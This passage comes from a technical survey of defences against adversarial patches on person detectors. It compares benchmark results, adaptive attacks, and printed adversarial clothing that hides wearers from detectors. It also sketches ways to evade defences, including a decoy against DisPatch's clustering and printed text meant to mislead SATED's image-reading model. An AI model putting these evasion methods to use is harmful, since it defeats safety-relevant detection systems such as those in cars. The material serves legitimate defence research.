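Jing and colleagues tested SATED with three different smoothers and kept everything else the same. Navier–Stokes inpainting uses equations from fluid dynamics to extend colours and edges into the gap. The table gives mAP. The first patch is by Thys and colleagues, P1 to P3 are naturalistic, and T-SEA is a later attack designed to transfer between detectors.

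| Replacement | Thys patch | P1 | P2 | P3 | T-SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.9 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| Navier–Stokes | 88.8 | 79.6 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 76.5 |
| Generator with written instruction | 91.4 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 91.8 | 80.8 |

The generator did best against every patch, beating black fill by as much as 13 points. The simpler inpainting was better than black fill for two patches and worse for three. Lin and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they added a generator to NutNet. Average precision on YOLOv2 was about four points higher than with grey fill, but the number of images processed per second fell by more than half.

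Both comparisons used patches on people, where a generator mostly has to produce clothing. That is easier than reconstructing a particular road sign. mAP is also a poor measure of invented objects.

The choice of fill matters less when the patch hides nothing important. *DisPatch* tests defences on APRICOT's photographs of printed hallucination patches. Across three detectors, false detections at the patch occurred in 42.4 per cent of cases without a defence, 25.0 per cent with NutNet's grey fill and 24.8 per cent with DisPatch. But SAC, which fills the patch with black, raised the rate on the SSD detector from 31.5 to 43.7 per cent. The researchers saw Faster R-CNN and SSD mistake PAD's black areas for objects, which may also explain SAC's result.

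In hiding attacks, the size of the patch can matter more than any other factor. Lin and colleagues compared NutNet with plain grey patches of the same size, which show roughly what a perfect mask with a grey fill would achieve. When the patch was 0.2 times as high as the diagonal of the person's box, average precision was 76.2 with NutNet and 79.8 with the grey patch. At 0.4 times the diagonal, the scores were 34.4 and 33.4. NutNet had removed nearly all of the computed pattern's effect, but the patch covered too much of most people for the detector to find them.

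### Attacks that try to look reconstructable

An attacker can target NutNet or DisPatch with the kind of joint attack that defeated SAC and PatchZero. In both cases, the oracle measures how badly a network reproduces the patch, so the attacker looks for a patch that fools the detector and is easy to reproduce:

minimise over p: L(p) + α · R(p)

L is the usual attack loss, which is low when the detector misses the person. R is the difference between the patch and its reconstruction, and α sets the weight given to evading the defence. Both teams ran this attack against YOLOv3 on INRIA, starting from the method by Thys and colleagues. The table gives average precision. The two baselines differ because each team made its own patches.

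| Defence | Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Ordinary | 20.6 | 83.7 |
| NutNet | Joint, α below 1 | 42.9 | 76.9 |
| NutNet | Joint, α above 1 | 63.0 | 80.5 |
| DisPatch | Ordinary | 49.8 | 90.3 |
| DisPatch | Joint, α = 0.5 | 76.1 | 90.8 |
| DisPatch | Joint, α = 5 | 85.7 | 90.4 |

The joint patches did much less harm to the undefended detector. This supports the weaker version of the third premise, that patches can evade the oracle but lose most of their effect. The attack still lowered NutNet's score by almost seven points but hardly changed DisPatch's.

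Both teams explain this by comparing two gradients, one for fooling the detector and one for evading the defence. The gradients pointed in largely opposite directions throughout the optimisation, so progress on one goal tended to undo progress on the other. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gradient of the whole objective is zero at the best compromise for any α, so ∇L = −α∇R. The two gradients are therefore exactly opposed at that point, however effective the patch is.

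The tests also left out attacks that might work better. For DisPatch, the smallest positive α tested was 0.5, and even that reduced the patch's effect on the undefended detector by more than half. Lin and colleagues argue that an attacker can't optimise directly through NutNet because its masks block gradients, but attackers have used BPDA to get around that obstacle since 2018.

DisPatch's clustering step might be vulnerable to a decoy. Suppose 95 per cent of an image's pixels have a reconstruction distance of 0.05 and a patch covering 3 per cent has a distance of 0.4. K-means puts the patch in its own group, and DisPatch replaces it. If the attacker then adds a harmless object that covers the remaining 2 per cent and has a distance of 1.0, the best division into two groups puts this decoy in one and everything else, including the patch, in the other. DisPatch would then replace the decoy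 and leave the patch alone. Such an object may be difficult to make in practice, but the joint attacks didn't test this weakness.

The ODDR paper tested patches whose pixel values matched those of clean fragments in mean and spread. These were harder to isolate as outliers but also less effective. The paper also tested a patch that was simplified at every step of its optimisation to help it survive ODDR's own simplification, but the patch lost its adversarial effect. Neither experiment rules out a patch built from a few strong, regular patterns.

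For SATED, Jing and colleagues say only that they designed an adaptive attack and that it had almost no effect. An obvious attack would use a patch that fits its surroundings, such as a logo on a T-shirt or a poster in a shop window, because SATED instructs the model to reconsider anything related to its surroundings. An attacker could also print text on the patch calling it an ordinary sign, because the model that judges the image can read text.

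## Tests across many attacks, detectors and physical scenes

Most of the results so far come from teams that tested their own defences, each with different patches, detectors and settings. Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on 11 existing defences, which makes the scores easier to compare. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then attacked nine defences with one printed outfit.

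### The benchmark

The benchmark uses 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, including Faster R-CNN, the transformer-based DDETR and five versions of YOLO. Zheng and colleagues ran eight of the methods against every detector, which gave 88 patches, and the other five against one or two detectors each, which gave six more. They pasted each of the 94 patches into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, producing 94,000 images. For hiding attacks, they pasted the patch onto every person in the photograph.

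The eight main methods represent only five basic approaches, because three are versions of T-SEA and two are versions of AdvTexture. The attacker knows the detector's weights but knows nothing about the defence, except in a separate adaptive test.

Nine of the defences are uncertified, and the other two are DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Four have not come up before:

- Adyolo adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLO detector recognises.
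- Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict.
- Zmask looks for regions that produce unusually strong activity inside the detector.
- DIFFender finds and repairs patches with a diffusion model guided by text prompts. Its published code was incomplete, so the team had to rebuild part of it, which may have affected its score.

The table gives average precision for detecting people, averaged over the 11 detectors. For each detector, the last column uses only the most damaging of the eight main attacks.

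| Defence | No attack | Average of attacks | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | – | 30.7 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 69.3 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 66.1 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 64.7 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 86.6 | 71.6 | 51.2 |
| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 | 48.2 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 41.5 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 36.6 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 40.8 |

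The benchmark lists the undefended score of 30.7 beside the defences' averages, but that score probably belongs in the last column, because it is too low to be the average over all eight attacks. The undefended scores for five of the attacks add up to 259.6, so the average over all eight would be at least 32.4 even if the other three had lowered average precision to zero. Across the five attacks, NutNet raised average precision from 51.9 to 76.5, a gain of about 25 points, whereas the printed figures would give a gain of 46.

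NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard did clearly better than the rest, with only small differences between them. NutNet was also among the fastest, while PAD took about 30 seconds per image. SAC was the fastest and did no harm to clean images, but it gave much less protection than in its developers' own tests.

Of the three leading defences, NutNet lowered average precision on clean images the most, by 3.3 points overall and by 8.4 on YOLOv7. Lin and colleagues had measured a loss of one point on YOLOv3. Under attack, YOLOv7 scored 63.7 with NutNet and 65.1 with no defence, so a defence that is among the best on average can still be a poor choice for a particular detector.

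### False people, several patches and different fills

The much smaller test of hallucination attacks used one patch, computed to make YOLOv2 report a person, on six detectors. PAD and NutNet reduced the average precision of the false "person" detections to zero on all six. SAC roughly halved it on YOLOv2, from 35.4 to 18.2, but raised it from 3.0 to 7.0 on SSD, where *DisPatch* also found that SAC increased false detections. Adyolo worsened the results on five of the six detectors. Its patch finder can also recognise people, and it classified the patch as one.

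Adding more patches lowered scores only moderately. YOLOv3's average precision with NutNet fell from 87.4 under one T-SEA patch to 82.1 under three. SAC's score fell from 61.9 with one patch to 58.5 with two, so the failure of its shape completion on two equal patches seems to have mattered little here. ObjectSeeker barely changed, at 69.2 and 68.9. These scores are well below those of the leading uncertified defences, although average precision does not measure what a certified defence can prove.

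The defences found larger patches more easily, but the detectors still did worse on the defended images when the patches were larger. This fits the division into oracle and smoother, because a larger patch gives the oracle more to recognise but leaves less of the person for the smoother to preserve.

Zheng and colleagues also compared black, grey and inpainted fills and found that the choice made little difference overall. Black did better than grey, and inpainting helped some defences but hurt others. Jing and colleagues, however, found that filling with a generator worked clearly better than black fill in SATED. Their masks contained few natural pixels and the generator received a written instruction for each image, so a good fill may only help when the rest of the defence works well.

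### Finding a patch and stopping it

Many papers judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches, usually measured as the IoU between its mask and the true patch. But IoU doesn't distinguish between masking background and missing part of the patch. Suppose a patch has 40 × 40 = 1,600 pixels. A mask that covers all of it plus 1,600 pixels of background has an IoU of 1,600 / 3,200 = 0.50. A mask that covers 1,280 patch pixels and no background has an IoU of 1,280 / 1,600 = 0.80, even though it leaves 320 of the attacker's pixels in the image.

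The scores also depend on whether researchers add up the pixels from all images before dividing, or calculate the IoU for each image and take the mean. If a defence finds 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel patch and misses a 100-pixel patch in another image, the pooled score is 9,000 / 10,100 = 0.89 and the mean is 0.45. SAC, Adyolo, NAPGuard and NutNet all had higher pooled scores than mean scores, which suggests that they were better at finding large patches than small ones.

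Zheng and colleagues found that NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than the other defences, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. Against one version of AdvTexture, for example, NAPGuard had a pooled IoU of 49 per cent and NutNet 44 per cent, but average precision was 68.2 with NAPGuard and 80.2 with NutNet.

They recommend judging defences by the average precision of the attacked object, because it agrees closely with defence performance. That agreement is unsurprising, since they measure defence performance by the attack success rate, and both numbers come from the detector's output. Their warning against using patch-detection accuracy is more useful. Average precision for people also does not measure how much the defence harms detection of cars, signs and everything else in the scene.

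### Naturalistic patches as the hard case

The premise that an oracle can distinguish patches from natural content is easiest to doubt when the patch shows something ordinary. Two of the benchmark's attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, produce pictures of dogs by searching the images a generator can make for one that also fools the detector. GNAP uses a generative adversarial network, an earlier type of image generator, and DM-NAP uses a diffusion model to make a Pomeranian.

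The table gives average precision for people with each defence.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| AdvTexture (one version) | 44.4 | 58.8 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| GNAP dog | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP dog | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 81.3 |

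The defences gained far fewer points against the dog patches, but these patches had also lowered the score much less, so there was less to recover. Zheng and colleagues conclude that naturalistic patches evade defences more effectively. Relative to the clean score of 92.7, PAD recovered 50 and 62 per cent of the points lost to the two dog patches, compared with 59 to 66 per cent for the other three patches. Some of the remaining loss must come from covering part of each person, but the benchmark didn't test a plain grey patch, which would show how much.

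SAC failed much more clearly on the dogs. Its masks had a pooled IoU of 21 to 32 per cent with the other three patches and at most 1.3 per cent with the dogs. Adyolo's performance fell similarly. PAD, which never trains on patches, had an IoU of 21 to 24 per cent with the other patches and 19 to 25 per cent with the dogs. The dogs were therefore hard to find mainly for defences trained on example patches.

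Zheng and colleagues found little difference in frequency content between naturalistic patches and the others, so fine detail can't explain why only the dog patches escaped detection. Earlier researchers had thought that the harmful part of a patch lies in its high frequencies, and that naturalistic patches are hard to find because their fine detail resembles the surroundings.

They then measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is the distance between summaries of the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. Among patches made to attack Faster R-CNN, the three ordinary kinds were 57 to 75 from one another, while the dog patches were 149 to 173 from the ordinary ones. A segmenter trained on ordinary patches was therefore trained on little that resembles the dog patches.

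Whether a patch is unfamiliar to the defence seems to matter more than whether it looks natural. One AdvTexture patch, made to attack YOLOv2, doesn't look natural but was unusually far from the other ordinary patches. NAPGuard scored only 47.5 against it, compared with 72.9 against T-SEA on the same detector.

The same measurements give the premise some support. If the dogs were indistinguishable from natural content, they should be close to clean images. For Faster R-CNN, their distances from clean images were 156 and 159, compared with 91 to 127 for the ordinary patches. For DDETR, the dogs were about as far from clean images as the ordinary patches were. An oracle that models the distribution of clean images might therefore be able to detect the dogs, even if a patch segmenter can't. But FID compares whole sets of images, so it can't show that an oracle would detect a single dog on a single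 shirt.

A picture of a dog on a shirt is also normal. If a harmful dog picture and a harmless one look equally natural, the oracle has to remove both or neither. Removing both may be acceptable for a system that only needs to find people.

### Training on more varied patches

If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on a wider range of patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 60 per cent of their images and tested each against seven attacks. They report an improvement of 15.09 per cent, which is the mean of the 21 gains in average precision, measured in points. SAC's rise from 4.2 to 71.3 against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch meant for clothing, raised the mean considerably. The median gain was about 8 points.

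Against the dog patches, the gains ranged from 5.6 to 14.3 points. However, the training images appear to have contained the same dog patches as the test images, pasted into other photographs. The result shows that a segmenter can learn to recognise a naturalistic patch it has seen, but an attacker could generate a new one.

The test held out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, and retraining helped against both. NAPGuard rose from 52.2 to 73.2 on AdvCloak and from 50.2 to 70.9 on AdvTshirt, while Adyolo reached only 22.4 and 37.5. Neither attack produces naturalistic patches, so the benchmark doesn't show whether varied training helps against new naturalistic patches.

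The choice of training examples mattered as well as their number. Zheng and colleagues also retrained the defences on APRICOT's 1,011 photographs, which lowered NAPGuard's score on AdvCloak to 43.9. Retraining SAC on a dataset of 25 patch types raised its score on the same attack to 63.2. This was most of the improvement it gained from the new dataset, which raised its score to 71.3.

### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

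Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers for five of the defences, including SAC and NutNet, and designed new ones for the others. For Adyolo and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the attack's loss. For local gradient smoothing, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels, they rewarded smooth patches. They couldn't trace gradients through Segment Anything, which PAD uses, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings instead.

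SAC was easy to bypass, and PAD remained relatively robust. DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi also lost comparatively little. Zheng and colleagues give three reasons for such robustness:

- PAD relies on a large, complex model that is difficult to optimise against.
- DIFFender's diffusion model is random, so the attacker's gradients vary from run to run.
- Zmask and Jedi look for properties that an effective patch seems to need, such as high entropy, so suppressing the property weakens the attack.

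Only the reason given for Zmask and Jedi concerns whether a successful patch exists, not just how hard one is to find. The adaptive attack on PAD was also indirect, because it never optimised against PAD's own scores.

In this test, a defence is robust if an adaptive attack did little more damage than an ordinary one. Zmask and Jedi were already among the weakest defences under ordinary attack, at 56.7 and 58.9, so they had less protection to lose. Defences built on the most promising property for resisting adaptive attacks were not yet strong.

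### Printed patches and clothing

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of their patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from many angles. Attacks weakened with distance, with average precision rising from about 60 to 85 per cent. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where the whole patch is visible. The 540 frames include only 18 per patch, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle.

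Defences that did well on digital patches generally also did well on printed ones. PAD was the exception and did worse than several otherwise weaker methods, because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that such tests make defences look better than they are by using small patches. They began with FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong features inside the detector and makes no assumption about a patch's size. Following Thys and colleagues, they set the side of the patch to 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's box. At this size, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 37.3 without the defence and more than 53 with it, even against an adaptive patch, which is computed to beat FNC. An adaptive patch 1.5 times as wide and as high removed the benefit of FNC.

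For a pedestrian whose box measures 100 × 200 pixels, the smaller patch covers 2,000 pixels, or 10 per cent of the box, and the larger one covers 22.5 per cent. A pedestrian carrying a board that size would look odd, but clothing covers even more of the body without attracting notice.

The team therefore computed a pattern for a shirt and trousers. They rendered a three-dimensional figure in the clothes from different angles against photographs, and adjusted the pattern to hide the figure from Faster R-CNN. At each step, they shifted the pattern slightly on the figure, because printed cloth never sits on a real body exactly as planned. They optimised the final version jointly against the undefended detector, one with FNC, and one with adversarial training against faint noise, but not against the other seven defences.

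Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack succeeded if the detector returned no "person" box with confidence and IoU both above 0.5. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better for the defence.

| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for three models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training | 5.5 | 64.8 |
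| IDBD | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| UDF | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| APE | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 98.4 |

IDBD detects high entropy and strong contrast, UDF adds a trained frame around the image, and APE limits unusual features in suspicious regions. The final outfit's attack success rate was at least 64 per cent against each of them. From the front, the outfit hid the wearer more than 80 per cent of the time under every defence.

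Adding defended models to the optimisation made the attack much more effective. Adversarial training stopped almost every attack by clothes made for the undefended detector, but failed in nearly two thirds of frames against the outfit optimised to evade it. Local gradient smoothing also became much weaker, although the attack hadn't targeted it, so a pattern that evades some defences can evidently evade others.

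These are the strongest physical results against patch defences so far, but the test used only two people of similar height. All the rates are multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 frames per result. The test also had no photographed control with ordinary clothes. In the digital test, the undefended detector still scored 88.5 when the clothes had a random pattern, so it was the computed pattern that hid the figure there.

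With SAC, average precision on the random-pattern control fell to 48.5, apparently because SAC treated harmless but unusual clothing as a patch and removed enough of it to hide many of the figures. On the printed outfits, success rates with SAC were identical to those with the undefended detector, so SAC apparently removed nothing that affected the result.

### Why large patterns strain these defences

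Removing a small patch from a person leaves the head, legs and most of the outline, but removing a shirt and trousers leaves only the head, the hands and a blank area where the body was. Even with a perfect oracle, the smoother would then have to reconstruct most of the body, which a black or grey fill can't do. Lin and colleagues' plain grey patches showed the same problem on a smaller scale.

Many oracles are also designed for small patches. SAC's shape completion stops at a maximum size, and PAD and ODDR mark only a fixed share of the image as suspicious. PAD also compares each region with its neighbours, but in the middle of a patterned shirt the neighbours belong to the same pattern. A larger patch also helps the attacker, because more pixels give the optimiser more ways to evade the defence and fool the detector at the same time.

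PBCAT changes the detector, so it doesn't have to remove anything. It did fairly well against two earlier kinds of adversarial clothing in digital tests by Li and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Li's, did not test PBCAT against the new outfit.

### APEX and three difficult kinds of patch

A later defence, APEX, deals with patches at the other end of the scale. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, published at USENIX Security 2026, argue that defences miss small or inconspicuous patches because the rest of the image dilutes the signal. A patch of 30 × 30 pixels fills 0.5 per cent of a 416 × 416 image but 4.5 per cent of a box of 100 × 200 pixels around a pedestrian. APEX therefore inspects people one at a time:

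1. Run the detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, and cut out every box it returns. A hiding attack usually pushes a person's score below 0.5 but not below 0.1.
2. Blur each cut-out and measure the mutual information between neighbouring areas, as PAD does. Natural texture fades when blurred, while a patch's large colour blocks remain.
3. Make a second map of abrupt changes in the direction and strength of edges.
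4. Combine the two maps and use Segment Anything to find the exact outline of each suspicious region.
5. Fill the region with LaMa, an inpainting network that continues the surrounding structure.

As with PAD, the published formula for the second step appears to reward high mutual information, although according to the text, mutual information drops at a patch.

Wang and colleagues assembled three difficult test sets. Tiny patches cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, irregular patches are shaped like a flower, and background-coherent patches have high entropy and many edges, like their surroundings. APEX found substantially more patches than SAC, Jedi and PAD in all three sets, and SAC failed completely. The criterion for background coherence is rather loose, because a patch and a hedge can both have many edges without looking alike. These patches were also not computed to match the scene behind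 them.

APEX also did well on naturalistic patches. On YOLOv3, the GNAP dog lowered mAP to 22.5, and defences raised it to 45.6 (SAC), 65.4 (PAD) and 78.6 (APEX). The dog did more damage in these tests than the patch by Thys and colleagues, which left mAP at 38.5. The benchmark found the reverse, with undefended scores of 73.5 for the dog and 33.9 for the Thys patch. The two teams' setups differ, so it remains unclear how much harm a naturalistic patch can do. This matters for the premise about attackers, because defenders can tolerate missing some naturalistic patches if looking natural removes most of a patch's effect.

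In the physical test, two people wore a printed, 28-centimetre-square patch by Thys and colleagues. The table gives success rates on YOLOv3 as percentages.

| Distance | No defence | SAC | PAD | Jedi | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 29.7 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 3 metres | 23.4 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The attack was weak to begin with, and Jedi did almost as well as APEX. SAC made no difference on this detector or the other four, which matches its result against the clothes. Jedi stopped most attacks with a small square patch, but the printed outfit succeeded against it 87.5 per cent of the time, although neither attack had targeted Jedi. The outfit was a much stronger attack even without a defence, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

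Changes in lighting had little effect on APEX, with attack success rates between 1.9 and 4.0 per cent from a dim hallway to daylight. Clothing mattered somewhat more. The rate was 1.9 per cent with a plain white shirt under the patch, 6.3 per cent with a striped one and 7.0 per cent with a checked one. These rates are all low, but patterned clothes evidently make a patch harder to separate from its surroundings.

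The adaptive tests added two terms to the loss in Thys and colleagues' attack, first separately and then together. One penalises the number of boxes the detector returns, to keep APEX from inspecting the person. The other makes the blurred patch match the mean and spread of the colours around it. APEX's scores fell only slightly.

Both terms look weak. A count of boxes above a threshold has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so as written it can't guide the optimiser. Matching the mean and spread of colours doesn't control mutual information, which depends on how pixels vary together. The edge map had no term of its own, even though Wang and colleagues say they designed an attack on it. An attack that directly lowered the scores in both maps would be a better test.

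APEX also assumes that the patch is on or near its target and doesn't cover it completely. The corner patches that Saha and colleagues used to hide objects elsewhere in the image could lie outside every box that APEX inspects. A full outfit comes close to covering its target completely, and Wang and colleagues did not test one. APEX takes 7 to 9 seconds to process each image on one graphics processor, which is far too slow for a car.

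### OODSmoother and SemPrior remain untested

None of these three studies tested SemPrior or the joint attack that Feng and colleagues ran against SAC and PatchZero. The benchmark's attacks on Adyolo and NAPGuard are the most similar to the joint attack, because they also add the defence's output to the loss. However, the benchmark reused the attack from SAC's own paper to test SAC, and none of the three studies includes PatchZero. The joint attack's results therefore still lack independent replication, although all three studies confirm that SAC is much weaker than its first results suggested.

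The benchmark's dogs would be a demanding test of SemPrior's colour rules, because a generator trained on photographs tends to produce colours that occur together in photographs. The printed clothes would test whether removing every badly coloured region leaves enough of a person to detect.
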